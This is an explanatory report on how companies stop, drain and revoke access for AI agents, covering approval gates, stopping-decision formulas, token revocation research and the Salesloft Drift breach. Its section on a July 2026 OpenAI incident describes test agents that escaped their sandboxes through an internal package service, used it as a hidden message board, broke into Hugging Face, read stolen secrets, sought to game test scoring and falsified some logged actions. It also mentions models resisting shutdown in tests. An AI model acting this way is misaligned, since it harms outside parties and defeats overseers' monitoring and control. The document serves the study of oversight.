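One common remedy is *durable execution*, a way of running long jobs so that they can resume after a crash. An engine such as Temporal keeps an *event history*, a permanent log of each step in a job. If the computer running the job crashes, another one reruns the code from the start, but uses the stored results of steps logged as complete instead of repeating them. It then continues from the first step without a stored result. For the packaging invoice, a replacement computer would find "payment sent" in the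 log and go on to update the accounts.

Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal. It passed the repetition test, even when Khan shut down the program and had a new one replay the whole history. But an action on one branch went ahead while a parallel branch waited for approval, and actions could take effect after a cancellation or a timeout. Khan doesn't count the parallel action as a violation of Temporal's guarantees, since nothing in its documentation implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

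According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, a step running on Temporal receives a cancellation only if it sends regular progress signals, called heartbeats, and even then it may ignore the cancellation. In Khan's test, a step that sent heartbeats stopped cleanly, while the same step without them completed its action.

Durable execution also leaves a small gap in its protection against repetition, because the engine logs a step only after it finishes. If the computer crashes after the bank has accepted a payment but before the engine has logged it, the engine will run the step again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* gives a duplicate charge as one possible result. A payment interrupted this way is at the committed-but-unconfirmed stage, and the log can't show whether it went through because that information is at the bank.

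### Idempotency keys

The bank can prevent the second payment if it can recognise the repeated request. The agent therefore attaches a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to its payment request for the packaging invoice and uses the same key whenever it retries. If the bank has already handled a request with that key, it doesn't pay again. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once.

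Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any repeat, even if that result was an error. If a repeat has the same key but different details, such as another amount, Stripe rejects it.

The key must stay the same across retries of one payment and differ between payments. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* warns that a key generated outside a recorded step will change when the job replays, so the receiving service will treat the retry as a new request. A safer key for the payments agent would combine the supplier's number with the invoice number, because neither changes when the agent restarts.

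The idempotency keys that prevent duplicate payments also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and it then treats a repeated request as new. If the manager stops the agent at 5 p.m. on Friday and restarts it 64 hours later, at 9 a.m. on Monday, any unconfirmed payment that the agent retries could go out twice. Staff should compare the open invoices with the bank's records before restarting the agent.

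Some services don't accept such keys. An ordinary email server, for example, won't recognise a second copy of a message as a repeat. For these cases, AWS lets developers choose *at-most-once* execution. The engine records that a step is starting before running it, and if the step is interrupted, the engine reports an error instead of trying again. Developers also have to turn off automatic retries. The supplier then gets at most one email, and after an interruption someone has to check whether it was sent.

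Keys prevent accidental repeats, but they don't stop an agent from making a wrong payment under a new key. They also don't delay a payment until a manager has decided.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel has three options when one branch needs approval. It can pause every other branch that contains an action, which loses much of the benefit of running in parallel. It can let those actions go ahead, as the tested frameworks did. Or it can check each action just before its commit point, using a component that the framework's scheduler doesn't control. A framework could build in such a component, but a company that uses several frameworks would then depend on every developer getting it right.

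Khan therefore built a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool does anything with an external effect, it sends the gate an identifier for the run and a key for the action, and it proceeds only if the gate releases the action. The gate applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone has decided.
- It never releases an action that someone has rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
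- It releases each action only once, so a restarted step can't repeat it.
- After someone cancels a run, it blocks every later action from that run, including those from leftover threads.

The gate holds individual actions rather than the whole agent, so the agent can keep reading invoices while a $48,000 payment waits for the manager's decision. Waiting therefore disrupts little of the agent's work, though it may plan its next steps using information that the decision will make out of date.

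When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no sensitive action went ahead during a pause. The gate also fixed the parallel-action failure on Temporal and every failure found in the six frameworks. Khan then ran 20 retail episodes from τ-bench with automatic approval to see whether the gate would interfere with legitimate work. It released all 20 actions submitted to it and added a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per action, in episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds, though 20 episodes is a small sample. When it saved every decision to disk to survive a crash, the gate handled about 12,000 requests per second, compared with the roughly 400 payments a day that the payments agent makes.

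All of these results hold only if every action with an external effect passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*. Connecting a Python tool to the gate takes only 22 lines of code. Finding every tool that needs this code is harder, especially in a system that staff have been extending for 14 months. If a developer misses one, its actions bypass the gate and nobody is warned.

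A company can reduce this risk by configuring the operating system so that the tools can reach only the gate's network address. A tool that the developers forgot to connect to the gate then produces an error the first time it tries to contact the bank. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need separate restrictions.

The business also comes to depend on the gate. If the gate fails, tools must stop acting, since letting them proceed would defeat its purpose, so a fault would halt all supplier payments. Khan built a version that runs on three servers. In one test, the lead server was killed and another took over within 1.9 seconds. Even when the gate works, it can't recall a payment it has already released.

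Khan both measured the problem and designed the solution, so independent tests of the gate would be valuable. The framework results are easier to trust because the tests are simple and other developers can rerun them.

### Draining

The company can reduce many of these problems by *draining* the agent, which means letting it complete its open tasks while giving it no new ones. New invoices wait or go to a clerk while the agent finishes the remaining 60. Staff don't have to work out which payments went through, and the agent can write down what it learned about each invoice.

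With 50 invoices arriving each hour and 60 open at any moment, the average invoice stays open for 72 minutes, so most would be finished within a few hours. But an invoice waiting for a supplier's explanation might stay open for a week. A drain therefore needs a deadline, after which somebody takes over any unfinished invoices.

Draining suits a planned stop, such as a change of model. It is much riskier when the manager suspects the agent is faulty or hijacked, because the agent keeps its credentials and continues working during the drain. If all 60 open invoices were at the $50,000 limit, it could still pay out $3 million. The actual sum would probably be far smaller, but the agent might also do things unrelated to the open invoices, such as changing its records or sending emails.

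An immediate stop avoids most of this risk but leaves invoices at all four stages. Staff can safely set aside the invoices the agent was still checking. They have to remove accepted payments from the queue and check the bank's records for every payment that may have been executing.

As a compromise, a company with a gate can let the agent finish its checks while the gate holds every payment and email for a person to approve. That person should work from the original invoice and order, because a suspect agent's summary may be wrong. At ten minutes per invoice, checking all 60 would take ten hours of staff time, or about an hour and a quarter if eight clerks split the work.

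## How the cost of stopping changes the decision to stop

Suppose the finance manager finds that the payments agent has sent $48,000 to a supplier nobody in the office recognises. The supplier may be new, with late paperwork, or an attacker may have taken over the agent. The manager can stop the agent now, investigate first, or let it carry on. The best choice depends on how likely it is that something is wrong, how much damage the agent could do, and how much stopping it would cost.

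### When to stop

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, whether through a fault or an attack. Let *L* be the further loss it will cause if it is misbehaving and nobody stops it. Let *C* be the cost of stopping it. Assume for now that stopping it prevents all further loss.

If the manager stops the agent, the company pays *C* whether or not the agent was at fault. If the manager lets it continue, the company loses *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which averages *pL*. Stopping is therefore cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

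*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a hijacked payments agent would send a criminal its hourly limit of $50,000, and the company would take 40 working hours to notice. The loss, *L*, would be $2 million. If stopping the agent costs $40,000, the manager should stop it when the probability of a hijacking, *p*, exceeds 2%. If preparation cuts that cost to $4,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%, so the manager can act on a much weaker suspicion.

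### Whether to investigate first

The manager can usually also investigate before deciding, for example by phoning the supplier. Suppose an investigation takes *t* hours and always gives the right answer, and a misbehaving agent costs the company *λ* (lambda) dollars an hour in the meantime.

Stopping first costs *C*. Investigating first costs nothing if the agent turns out to be sound, ignoring the investigators' time. If it is misbehaving, the company loses *λt* during the investigation and then pays *C* as well, because the manager has to stop the agent anyway. The average cost of investigating first is therefore *p*(*λt* + *C*). Stopping first is cheaper when *C* is less than this, which rearranges to

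*p*/(1 − *p*) > *C*/(*λt*)

The left side is the odds that the agent is misbehaving, so a probability of 75% gives odds of three to one. If *λ* is $50,000 an hour and the investigation takes half an hour, *λt* is $25,000. If a stop costs $40,000, the manager should stop the agent before investigating only when the odds exceed 1.6, a probability of about 62%. If a stop costs $4,000, the threshold falls to odds of 0.16, a probability of about 14%.

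These thresholds are much higher than 2% and 0.2% because half an hour's delay risks $25,000 rather than $2 million. They fall quickly as the investigation gets longer:

| Length of investigation | Stop first above this probability if a stop costs $40,000 | Stop first above this probability if a stop costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 62% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 29% | 4% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 1% |

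When a manager decides whether to stop an agent before investigating, the relevant cost is that of a false alarm, in which a sound agent is stopped and then restarted once the investigation clears it. If the agent is misbehaving, the company bears the cost of a long stop either way, so that cost doesn't affect the decision. A company with no replacement for its payments agent might still tolerate a half-hour pause, which would delay only about 25 invoices, provided it can restart the agent cleanly.

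### Where the rules break down

The manager doesn't know *p*, because few companies have seen enough hijacked agents to estimate how common they are, and monitoring systems produce alerts rather than probabilities. Suppose that 2% of agents in this position are misbehaving, and that a monitor catches half of those but also wrongly flags 5% of sound agents. Among 1,000 agents, it would flag 10 of the 20 that are misbehaving and 49 of the 980 that are sound. A flagged agent would therefore have a 10 in 59 chance, or about 17%, of misbehaving. If an investigation takes half an hour, that probability justifies stopping the agent before investigating when a stop costs $4,000, but is far too low when a stop costs $40,000.

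If the monitor raises no alert, the probability falls only to about 1%. Even a 50% detection rate may be optimistic. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports tests of the monitoring Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Of 40 specially designed simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

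Some losses may also continue after a stop, because payments that the harness has already accepted can still go out. If a stop prevents only half the loss, the first threshold doubles from 2% to 4%. The stop may also do harm itself, and when an agent has undocumented dependencies, *C* can be as uncertain as *p*. If *C* exceeds *L*, the first threshold rises above 100%, and the company would save money by keeping the agent even if it knew the agent was stealing from it.

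Some losses are irreversible, and averaging gives them too little weight. A bankrupt company can't make up the loss in later years, and customers can't make leaked bank details secret again. The manager can usually reverse a mistaken stop within a day, so when there is a risk of irreversible harm, the manager has reason to stop at a lower probability than the formulas give.

The second rule also assumes that losses build up steadily. If an attacker could empty the account within half an hour, *λt* would equal the full $2 million, and the threshold for stopping before an investigation would fall from 62% to about 2%.

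### Why managers wait too long

Both rules count costs to the whole company, but the manager doesn't feel those costs equally. When a stop leaves suppliers unpaid, they phone the finance department the same afternoon, so the cost is immediate and someone is clearly responsible for it, while nobody sees the theft that the stop prevented.

Suppose the manager would take all the blame for a stop but only a quarter of the blame for a theft, because the security team and the software vendor would share the rest. The manager's personal threshold would then be 8%, compared with 2% for the company.

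A manager who follows the first rule perfectly will still look overcautious. Of 50 stops made at a probability of exactly 2%, about 49 will be false alarms. Together the 50 stops cost $2 million, as much as the one theft they prevent, but colleagues will remember 49 pointless interruptions. As stops become cheaper, the rule justifies stopping on weaker evidence, so the share of false alarms rises.

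The person with authority to stop an agent is often also responsible for its output. If the company judges the finance manager by how many invoices go out on time, every stop counts against the manager. Users may also resist a stop for their own reasons. Pentagon staff, for example, put off giving up a tool they preferred.

### Stop-work authority in other industries

Many dangerous industries give workers formal authority to stop a job that looks unsafe, but workers can still be afraid to use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work.

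A review of safety culture just before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster found a similar fear. Only 46.3% of participants felt they could report, without fear of reprisal, an action of theirs that had created a risk, such as dropping an object from a height. The figure comes from a talk by Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the US Chemical Safety Board, recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018). The question was about admitting mistakes, but people who are afraid to report a dropped tool will probably hesitate to halt drilling. The board later recommended stop-work authority that lets workers turn to the regulator if a dispute remains unresolved.

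*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a water utility where stopping work was routine. Havinga rode along with six repair crews during a three-month study. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it back to the dispatchers with a note of what the job needed. One-person crews handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. The crews didn't have to justify these decisions, and they regarded them as part of getting the work done rather than as safety decisions.

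Written procedures had little influence. Havinga saw only one job stop because of a checklist requirement, when a crew needed a rail observer before it could work beside a railway. Crews generally ignored requirements they considered impossible to meet, since the next crew would have faced the same problem.

Crews tended to carry on when a job was urgent and no replacement crew was available. They also disliked leaving a half-finished job that created a hazard, such as an open hole. Havinga and colleagues suggest that organisations can encourage crews to stop by giving them other ways to get the job done that they can arrange themselves.

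This was a small study of one organisation, and a crew that hands over a leaking pipe isn't accusing anyone of misbehaviour. But it suggests that a finance manager would find it easier to stop the payments agent if clerks were ready to take over, and that a policy permitting the stop would probably help less.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

OpenAI staff had several chances to stop a group of AI agents before they broke into another company's systems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, they ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, which they found ways to use as a message board and a route to the internet.

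METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

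OpenAI's technical report describes the missed opportunities. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

Artifactory stopped working on July 4 because of the agents' heavy use. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, but those leading the response didn't know about the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

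On July 19, an alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI continued testing after the June 27 alert. After the July 5 alert, the tests stopped briefly, but staff restarted them before understanding what the agents had been doing. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that the company had allowed testing to continue after both alerts, which is fully accurate only for June.

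These agents weren't embedded workers. No customers relied on the June run, and stopping it would probably have delayed some research and done little other harm. The responders already knew the agents were misusing Artifactory, so *p* was hardly in doubt. They probably underestimated *L*, perhaps because they thought agents in a test environment couldn't do much damage. A low cost of stopping doesn't help if the people responsible misjudge the danger.

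Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's blog post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says they "could have".

The eventual stop was much wider than a stop in June would have been. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the model family mainly responsible. It also paused one stage of training on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI described this as a "significant cost", though it was also preparing for a more capable model and might have tightened its safeguards anyway.

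### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI connected a staff alert system to AI monitors that read the models' written reasoning and check their actions. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false alarm.

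Under this procedure, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas they previously needed a reason to stop it. The procedure may also protect responders, who can point to a rule if a pause turns out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI is also defining who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

The procedure covers inconclusive investigations, which the second stopping rule leaves out. If the finance manager still has no answer after half an hour and doesn't expect one soon, the choice is again between stopping the agent and letting it carry on, so the first rule applies. A 17% probability is well above that rule's 2% threshold, so the manager should stop the agent even if that costs $40,000.

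If the procedure had been in force on July 19 and the first alert had immediately triggered a page, staff would have paused the agents by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents actually read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR can't confirm this because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. The estimate may also be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitor for the retrospective review. METR found that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so a monitor that relied on those records could miss something. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff on call on June 27 did not act.

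People still decide whether to stop an AI worker. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown. The company is also working on a way to end tests when nobody responds to a page.

### The case against hasty stops

An abrupt stop can cause a second incident. If the finance manager cuts off the payments agent without warning, staff may pay some suppliers twice while trying to clear the backlog, and an unpaid supplier may hold back a delivery the factory needs. If the agent was working correctly, the stop will have caused all the damage.

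The US government's order in June, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users within hours, drew a similar objection. In a letter, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but warned that even justifiable interventions can cause broader harm when the decision-making behind them is opaque, improvised or unpredictable. That is a reason to decide in advance who may stop a system and on what grounds, as OpenAI is now trying to do.

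The legal scholar Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that someone who employs a human agent can end the relationship, seek legal penalties or damage the agent's reputation. Fines, prison and disgrace may not deter an AI agent, which doesn't by default value money, freedom or its reputation, so termination is the main sanction left. Kolt warns that termination may be costly or impractical if it would cause significant economic losses or if the agent can resist being shut down. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests.

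Kolt's argument is a reason for caution both before giving an agent important work and before stopping it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a responsible director could not approve an autonomous agent without measures that limit the agent's authority and let the company revoke it. They reason that the law weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm, much as the first stopping rule weighs *C* against *pL*. If they are right, a company that made its agent too expensive to stop might struggle to use that expense as a defence.

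Managers may also overuse a cheap stop. If the monitor produces ten weak alerts a month and the manager stops the agent every time, at $4,000 per stop, the company will spend $480,000 a year. That is as much as it spent before on twelve stops at $40,000 each, though it may catch more problems. Frequent interruptions could also lead other departments to demand exemptions for the agents they depend on most, which are often the ones that could do the most damage.

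An attacker can exploit a low threshold for stopping the agent, too. Someone who can send the payments agent a convincing fake invoice, or plant a suspicious entry in its log, may be able to halt supplier payments without breaking into anything else. The attacker might want the work to go to hurried clerks, who may be easier to deceive than the agent. The company can make this tactic less useful by responding to an unconfirmed alert with a partial restriction, such as holding payments to new suppliers while the agent continues to pay the others.

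## Withdrawing access and quarantining the agent

The payments agent can act only because other systems accept its nine credentials. If the finance manager wants to stop the agent, or only hold its payments to new suppliers, those systems must start refusing requests they accepted a minute earlier. How long that takes depends on how the agent got its credentials and how often anyone checks them.

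### How an agent proves its identity

An agent normally gets access to a business system from an *issuer*, a server that decides which programs may do what. The agent proves its identity to the issuer and receives an *access token*, a code it attaches to each request. The system checks the token and carries out the request if the token covers it. When an agent acts for a particular person, the issuer also needs evidence that the person agreed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that this arrangement works well within one company's systems but less well when an agent crosses into another company's.

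The proof of identity is a weak point, because anyone who breaks into a server can copy a password stored there and use it elsewhere. South describes an alternative, a standard called SPIFFE, in which software confirms where a program is running and gives it a signed identity document that expires quickly and renews automatically. It works only for programs on machines the company controls, so the payments company could use it for the accounting system but probably not for the bank.

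Each agent also needs its own identity. If the payments agent shares an account with an agent that chases overdue invoices, disabling the account stops both, and nobody can tell from the log which one made the odd payment. If it uses a clerk's login, disabling it locks the clerk out too. Such sharing is common. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, commissioned the survey.

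Giving each agent a separate identity makes a false alarm less disruptive, because only the suspect agent stops. South also recommends tokens that name both the agent and the person it acts for, so that an investigator can tell the agent's actions from the person's.

When an organisation retires an agent for good, or suspects that someone has stolen its identity, South advises deleting that identity from every connected system, not just revoking the current credentials. If the agent has only sent one odd payment, disabling the identity is probably better, since the manager may want to use the agent again the same day.

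### How long access survives a revocation

A company can end a token's access in four main ways. It can issue tokens that last only a few minutes and let them expire. It can have the issuer notify every system that the token is no longer valid. It can make each system check the token with the issuer each time the agent uses it, although many systems save time by reusing the last result for a while. Or it can issue tokens that work only a fixed number of times, after which the agent must request a new one and the issuer can refuse.

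*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a limit for each method on how many unauthorised requests an agent can make after its access is revoked. For the first three methods, the limit is the agent's speed multiplied by the longest delay, which is respectively the token's lifetime, the time a notice takes to arrive, and that arrival time plus the interval between checks. For the fourth, the limit is the number of uses allowed, regardless of the agent's speed.

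Suppose the payments agent's tokens last 15 minutes, a notice takes five seconds to arrive, systems cache an answer for 60 seconds, and a use-limited token works 50 times. A hijacked agent might copy 100 supplier records a second, or keep paying invoices at its usual rate of 50 an hour.

| Method | Longest time access survives | Records copied | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for expiry | 15 minutes | 90,000 | 12 or 13 |
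| Notice from the issuer | 5 seconds | 500 | At most 1 |
| Check at use, with remembered answers | 65 seconds | 6,500 | At most 1 |
| Limit of 50 uses | Until the 50th use | 50 | 50 |

The use limit is by far the best protection against copying but the worst against bad payments. At 50 payments an hour, the token would last an hour, but an agent that made no payments for a month would still hold a working token. The payments company could combine the methods, with a 15-minute lifetime, a limit of five payments per token and a notice from the issuer. Access would then end at whichever came first.

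Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-software company Okta, also simulated the four methods. With an agent making 100 requests per time step and tokens lasting 60 steps, expiry allowed 6,000 unauthorised requests, checks at use allowed 2,400, notices allowed 500, and a 50-use limit allowed 50. Most of these results follow from the formulas, and they were identical in all ten runs. The simulation doesn't show how quickly real systems receive a notice.

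Short access token lifetimes also protect less than they seem to, because an access token often comes with a *refresh token*, which lasts much longer and lets the agent get new ones. If the operator revokes only the access token, the agent can immediately get another.

Systems that check with the issuer need a rule for when it doesn't respond. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents' actions, blocks all high-consequence actions until fresh information arrives. It also limits how long a system may rely on a stored response. A network fault could therefore halt supplier payments even when nobody suspects the agent.

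#### Revocations that arrive but don't take effect

The second row of the table rests on the assumption that a notice works once it is delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a notice gets only part of the way. They set up eight gateways between agents and their tools, each with its own copy of the agents' permissions. Two receivers each passed revocations on to four of the gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

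That receiver acknowledged the revocation and stored it, so the revocation appeared complete to the sender. But it never reached the receiver's four gateways. They were assigned 112 of the 225 calls and let all of them through, and each call created a file or a database entry. The result was the same in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built sets of 16 servers.

The proportion is almost exactly half because of how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, so a company can't use it to estimate how often revocations fail. They also tested a live agent that chose its own next step. With the fault in place, the agent's 344 calls after the revocation caused 145 changes. Without the fault, the gateways refused all 31 calls it made after the revocation.

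Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues it.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No further changes appear at the tools during a set period.

They call it complete only with evidence of the first, fifth and sixth stages. The finance manager should therefore confirm with the bank and the accounting system that both now refuse the agent's tokens, then watch the bank's own list of payments.

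### What outlives a revoked token

Even if every system refuses the payments agent's token, work the agent has already queued, scheduled or delegated can continue, as with any other stop. The bank program may check the agent's permission only when it accepts a payment. The agent may also have used its token to get another for a helper agent, or reserved money that another program will collect later.

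*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which all the usual signs of a successful stop are misleading. In the payments company, the example might involve a worker program that finance authorises to complete supplier payments and payroll authorises to pay wages. The payments agent reserves money at the bank and queues a message telling the worker to complete the payment. The operator then cancels the agent's task, revokes its token and sees its program exit. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker completes the payment.

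Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it would also stop wage payments. If the worker is left alone, it keeps the authority that finance withdrew, and payroll is still entitled to use the worker.

#### Zhu and Wang's protocol

Zhu and Wang call an original grant of authority a *root*. Their goal, *root-scoped quiescence*, is reached when one root can't cause any new action at the systems on an agreed list, and there is a record of everything those systems accepted under it beforehand. The protocol has six steps:

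1. The operator permanently records that the root's current version has ended. From then on, the issuer won't create, pass on or enlarge any authority under it.
2. The software finds all the work that depends on the ended root. It looks at which authorisation each task is actually using, because a task may have others available.
3. Each system installs a *fence*, a rule to refuse any further action under the ended root. Actions it accepted before the fence get a receipt.
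4. The software matches every message sent between systems with an outcome: a known program accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. Otherwise two systems could both report that they had no work left while a message was travelling between them.
5. Each system signs a report of its fence, its open tasks and anything it couldn't determine.
6. A verifier combines the reports and gives a verdict.

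When an authorisation is withdrawn, shared work can continue if the software moves it, in a single operation, to another authorisation that is valid and sufficient by itself. If finance withdrew its authorisation, the worker could keep a task that payroll had independently authorised. It couldn't keep the supplier payment, which payroll never approved, or a task that needed both departments' approval.

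The verifier returns one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means that every condition is met. *Not quiescent* means that the verifier found something still live, such as an open task. *Indeterminate* means that it found nothing live but lacks some evidence, perhaps because a supplier's system gives no way to check. Waiting longer never changes either of the other verdicts to quiescent. An indeterminate verdict is a reason for the finance manager to keep watching the bank account.

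#### The 17 tests

Zhu and Wang built a single-computer version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. In the main cases, a worker had scheduled an action before the operator intervened.

| Test | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task and do nothing else | 2 | The late action went through |
| End the root without a fence | 1 | The late action went through; not quiescent |
| End the root and install a fence | 2 | The fence refused the action; quiescent |
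| Do the same, then restart or use an out-of-date process | 2 | The fence refused the action; quiescent |
| Move shared work to another valid root | 1 | The work continued; quiescent |
| Accept two actions before the fence | 1 | Both got receipts; quiescent |
| Leave a task open or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| Leave out a fence or include a system that can't be checked | 2 | Indeterminate |
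| Misuse approvals, messages or certificates | 4 | The software refused each improper request |

All 17 outcomes matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker produced the same results, and it rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

In the first three rows, the scheduled action was the same and only the fence stopped it. Ending the root at the issuer therefore isn't enough to stop work already under way. But the actions were harmless entries in a local file, and no bank, email provider or cloud service took part. A company would have to persuade each supplier to install a fence or at least report what it had accepted. Many probably offer neither, so the verdict for them would stay indeterminate.

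A certificate of quiescence is also narrower than its name suggests. Other programs may still be running under other roots, and the agent's task may be half finished. Payments that the bank accepted before its fence remain paid, and any physical consequences remain. The certificate covers only the listed systems, so an undocumented dependency, such as a forgotten scheduled job on an unlisted server, could still act after the verifier had declared everything quiet.

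### Keeping work that has another authorisation

Withdrawing authority from a group of agents raises a simpler question first, which is who should lose it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw the agents as a network in which each arrow is a delegation from one agent to another. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If *G* is the network, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and reach means every agent with such a path, the agents that should lose authority are

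reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The backslash means "except", so the set contains the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but have none afterwards.

Suppose the shared worker passes some of its work to a currency-conversion agent. If finance withdraws its delegation, both agents are still authorized through payroll, so neither should stop. A system that automatically revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation would stop both and delay the wages.

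A revocation can also reach too few agents. If the currency agent belonged to another company and worked only for the payments agent, a revocation limited to the first company's systems would miss it. If finance and payroll both withdraw authorisation at once, a system that handles the two requests separately may process each as if the other department's authorisation were still in place, and leave the worker running with no valid authorisation.

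The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. Shared agents, which have more than one source of authority, appeared in 13 of the 25. In these runs, automatic revocation would have stopped 320 shared-agent cases that had another valid path, and VERA kept all of them. The researchers chose the workflows, so 13 in 25 doesn't show how common shared agents are in business.

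VERA's rule suits a company that is ending an assignment. It would be wrong if the manager suspected the shared worker itself, because a hijacked program is just as dangerous in its work for payroll. Liu and colleagues accept that a stolen key calls for revoking everything the affected agent holds. VERA's rule also doesn't fit tasks that need several approvals together, and VERA doesn't deliver the revocation to anyone.

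### How restoring or copying an agent revives its authority

Restoring a saved copy of an agent can also restore authority that was withdrawn. Suppose engineers copy the payments agent on Monday, the manager revokes its access on Tuesday, and the engineers restore the copy on Wednesday. If the copy includes the agent's old tokens, any system that hasn't received the revocation will accept them. If it includes a counter of the agent's spending this month, the counter returns to Monday's figure, and the agent can spend the same allowance again.

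Copying an agent causes a related problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. Each successor is acceptable on its own, so each inherits the full allowance, and together they can spend 200. If the operator revokes the original's access while one successor is offline, that successor may reconnect later and use its saved permissions. A crash during a replacement can leave both the old agent and the new one able to pay.

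The proposed remedy is to treat an agent's identity as separate from its files. Every restored or modified agent gets a new identity number and needs new permission, even if its files match an earlier version exactly. Restoring an agent does not restore the money it has spent. If an agent is replaced by two successors, they must split its remaining allowance. A single operation disables the old agent and activates the new ones. When an operator revokes an ancestor's authority, its descendants lose theirs as soon as they next try to act, unless someone outside the family has authorised them separately.

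In tests, 32 planned decisions came out as intended in each of two software arrangements. The prototype doesn't verify who is calling it, and its guarantees apply only to actions that pass through its control point. A company can apply the main idea without the rest of the design by leaving tokens out of saved copies and keeping spending records where a restore can't reset them. Keeping credentials in a separate vault, as Anthropic's design does, makes it easier to leave tokens out of the copies.

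### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves took data from hundreds of companies using tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat service owned by the software company Salesloft. Businesses use Drift to chat with visitors to their websites. To record sales leads, Drift held tokens for those businesses' accounts at Salesforce, which stores their customer data. Stopping the thefts eventually required suspending Drift entirely.

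Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that the thieves had used these tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts between August 8 and at least August 18. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, later traced the theft to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, which intruders had been entering since March. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

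On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. This ended Drift's access to Salesforce for every customer at once, but Drift also connected to other services. On August 28, Google's team reported that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read messages in a few Google accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, 16 days after the first mass revocation.

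Separate identities limit the damage only if their secrets aren't all stored in one place. Each Salesloft customer had its own tokens, which should have allowed the company to cut off only the affected ones. But the thieves had taken the tokens from a common source, and nobody could be sure which were safe.

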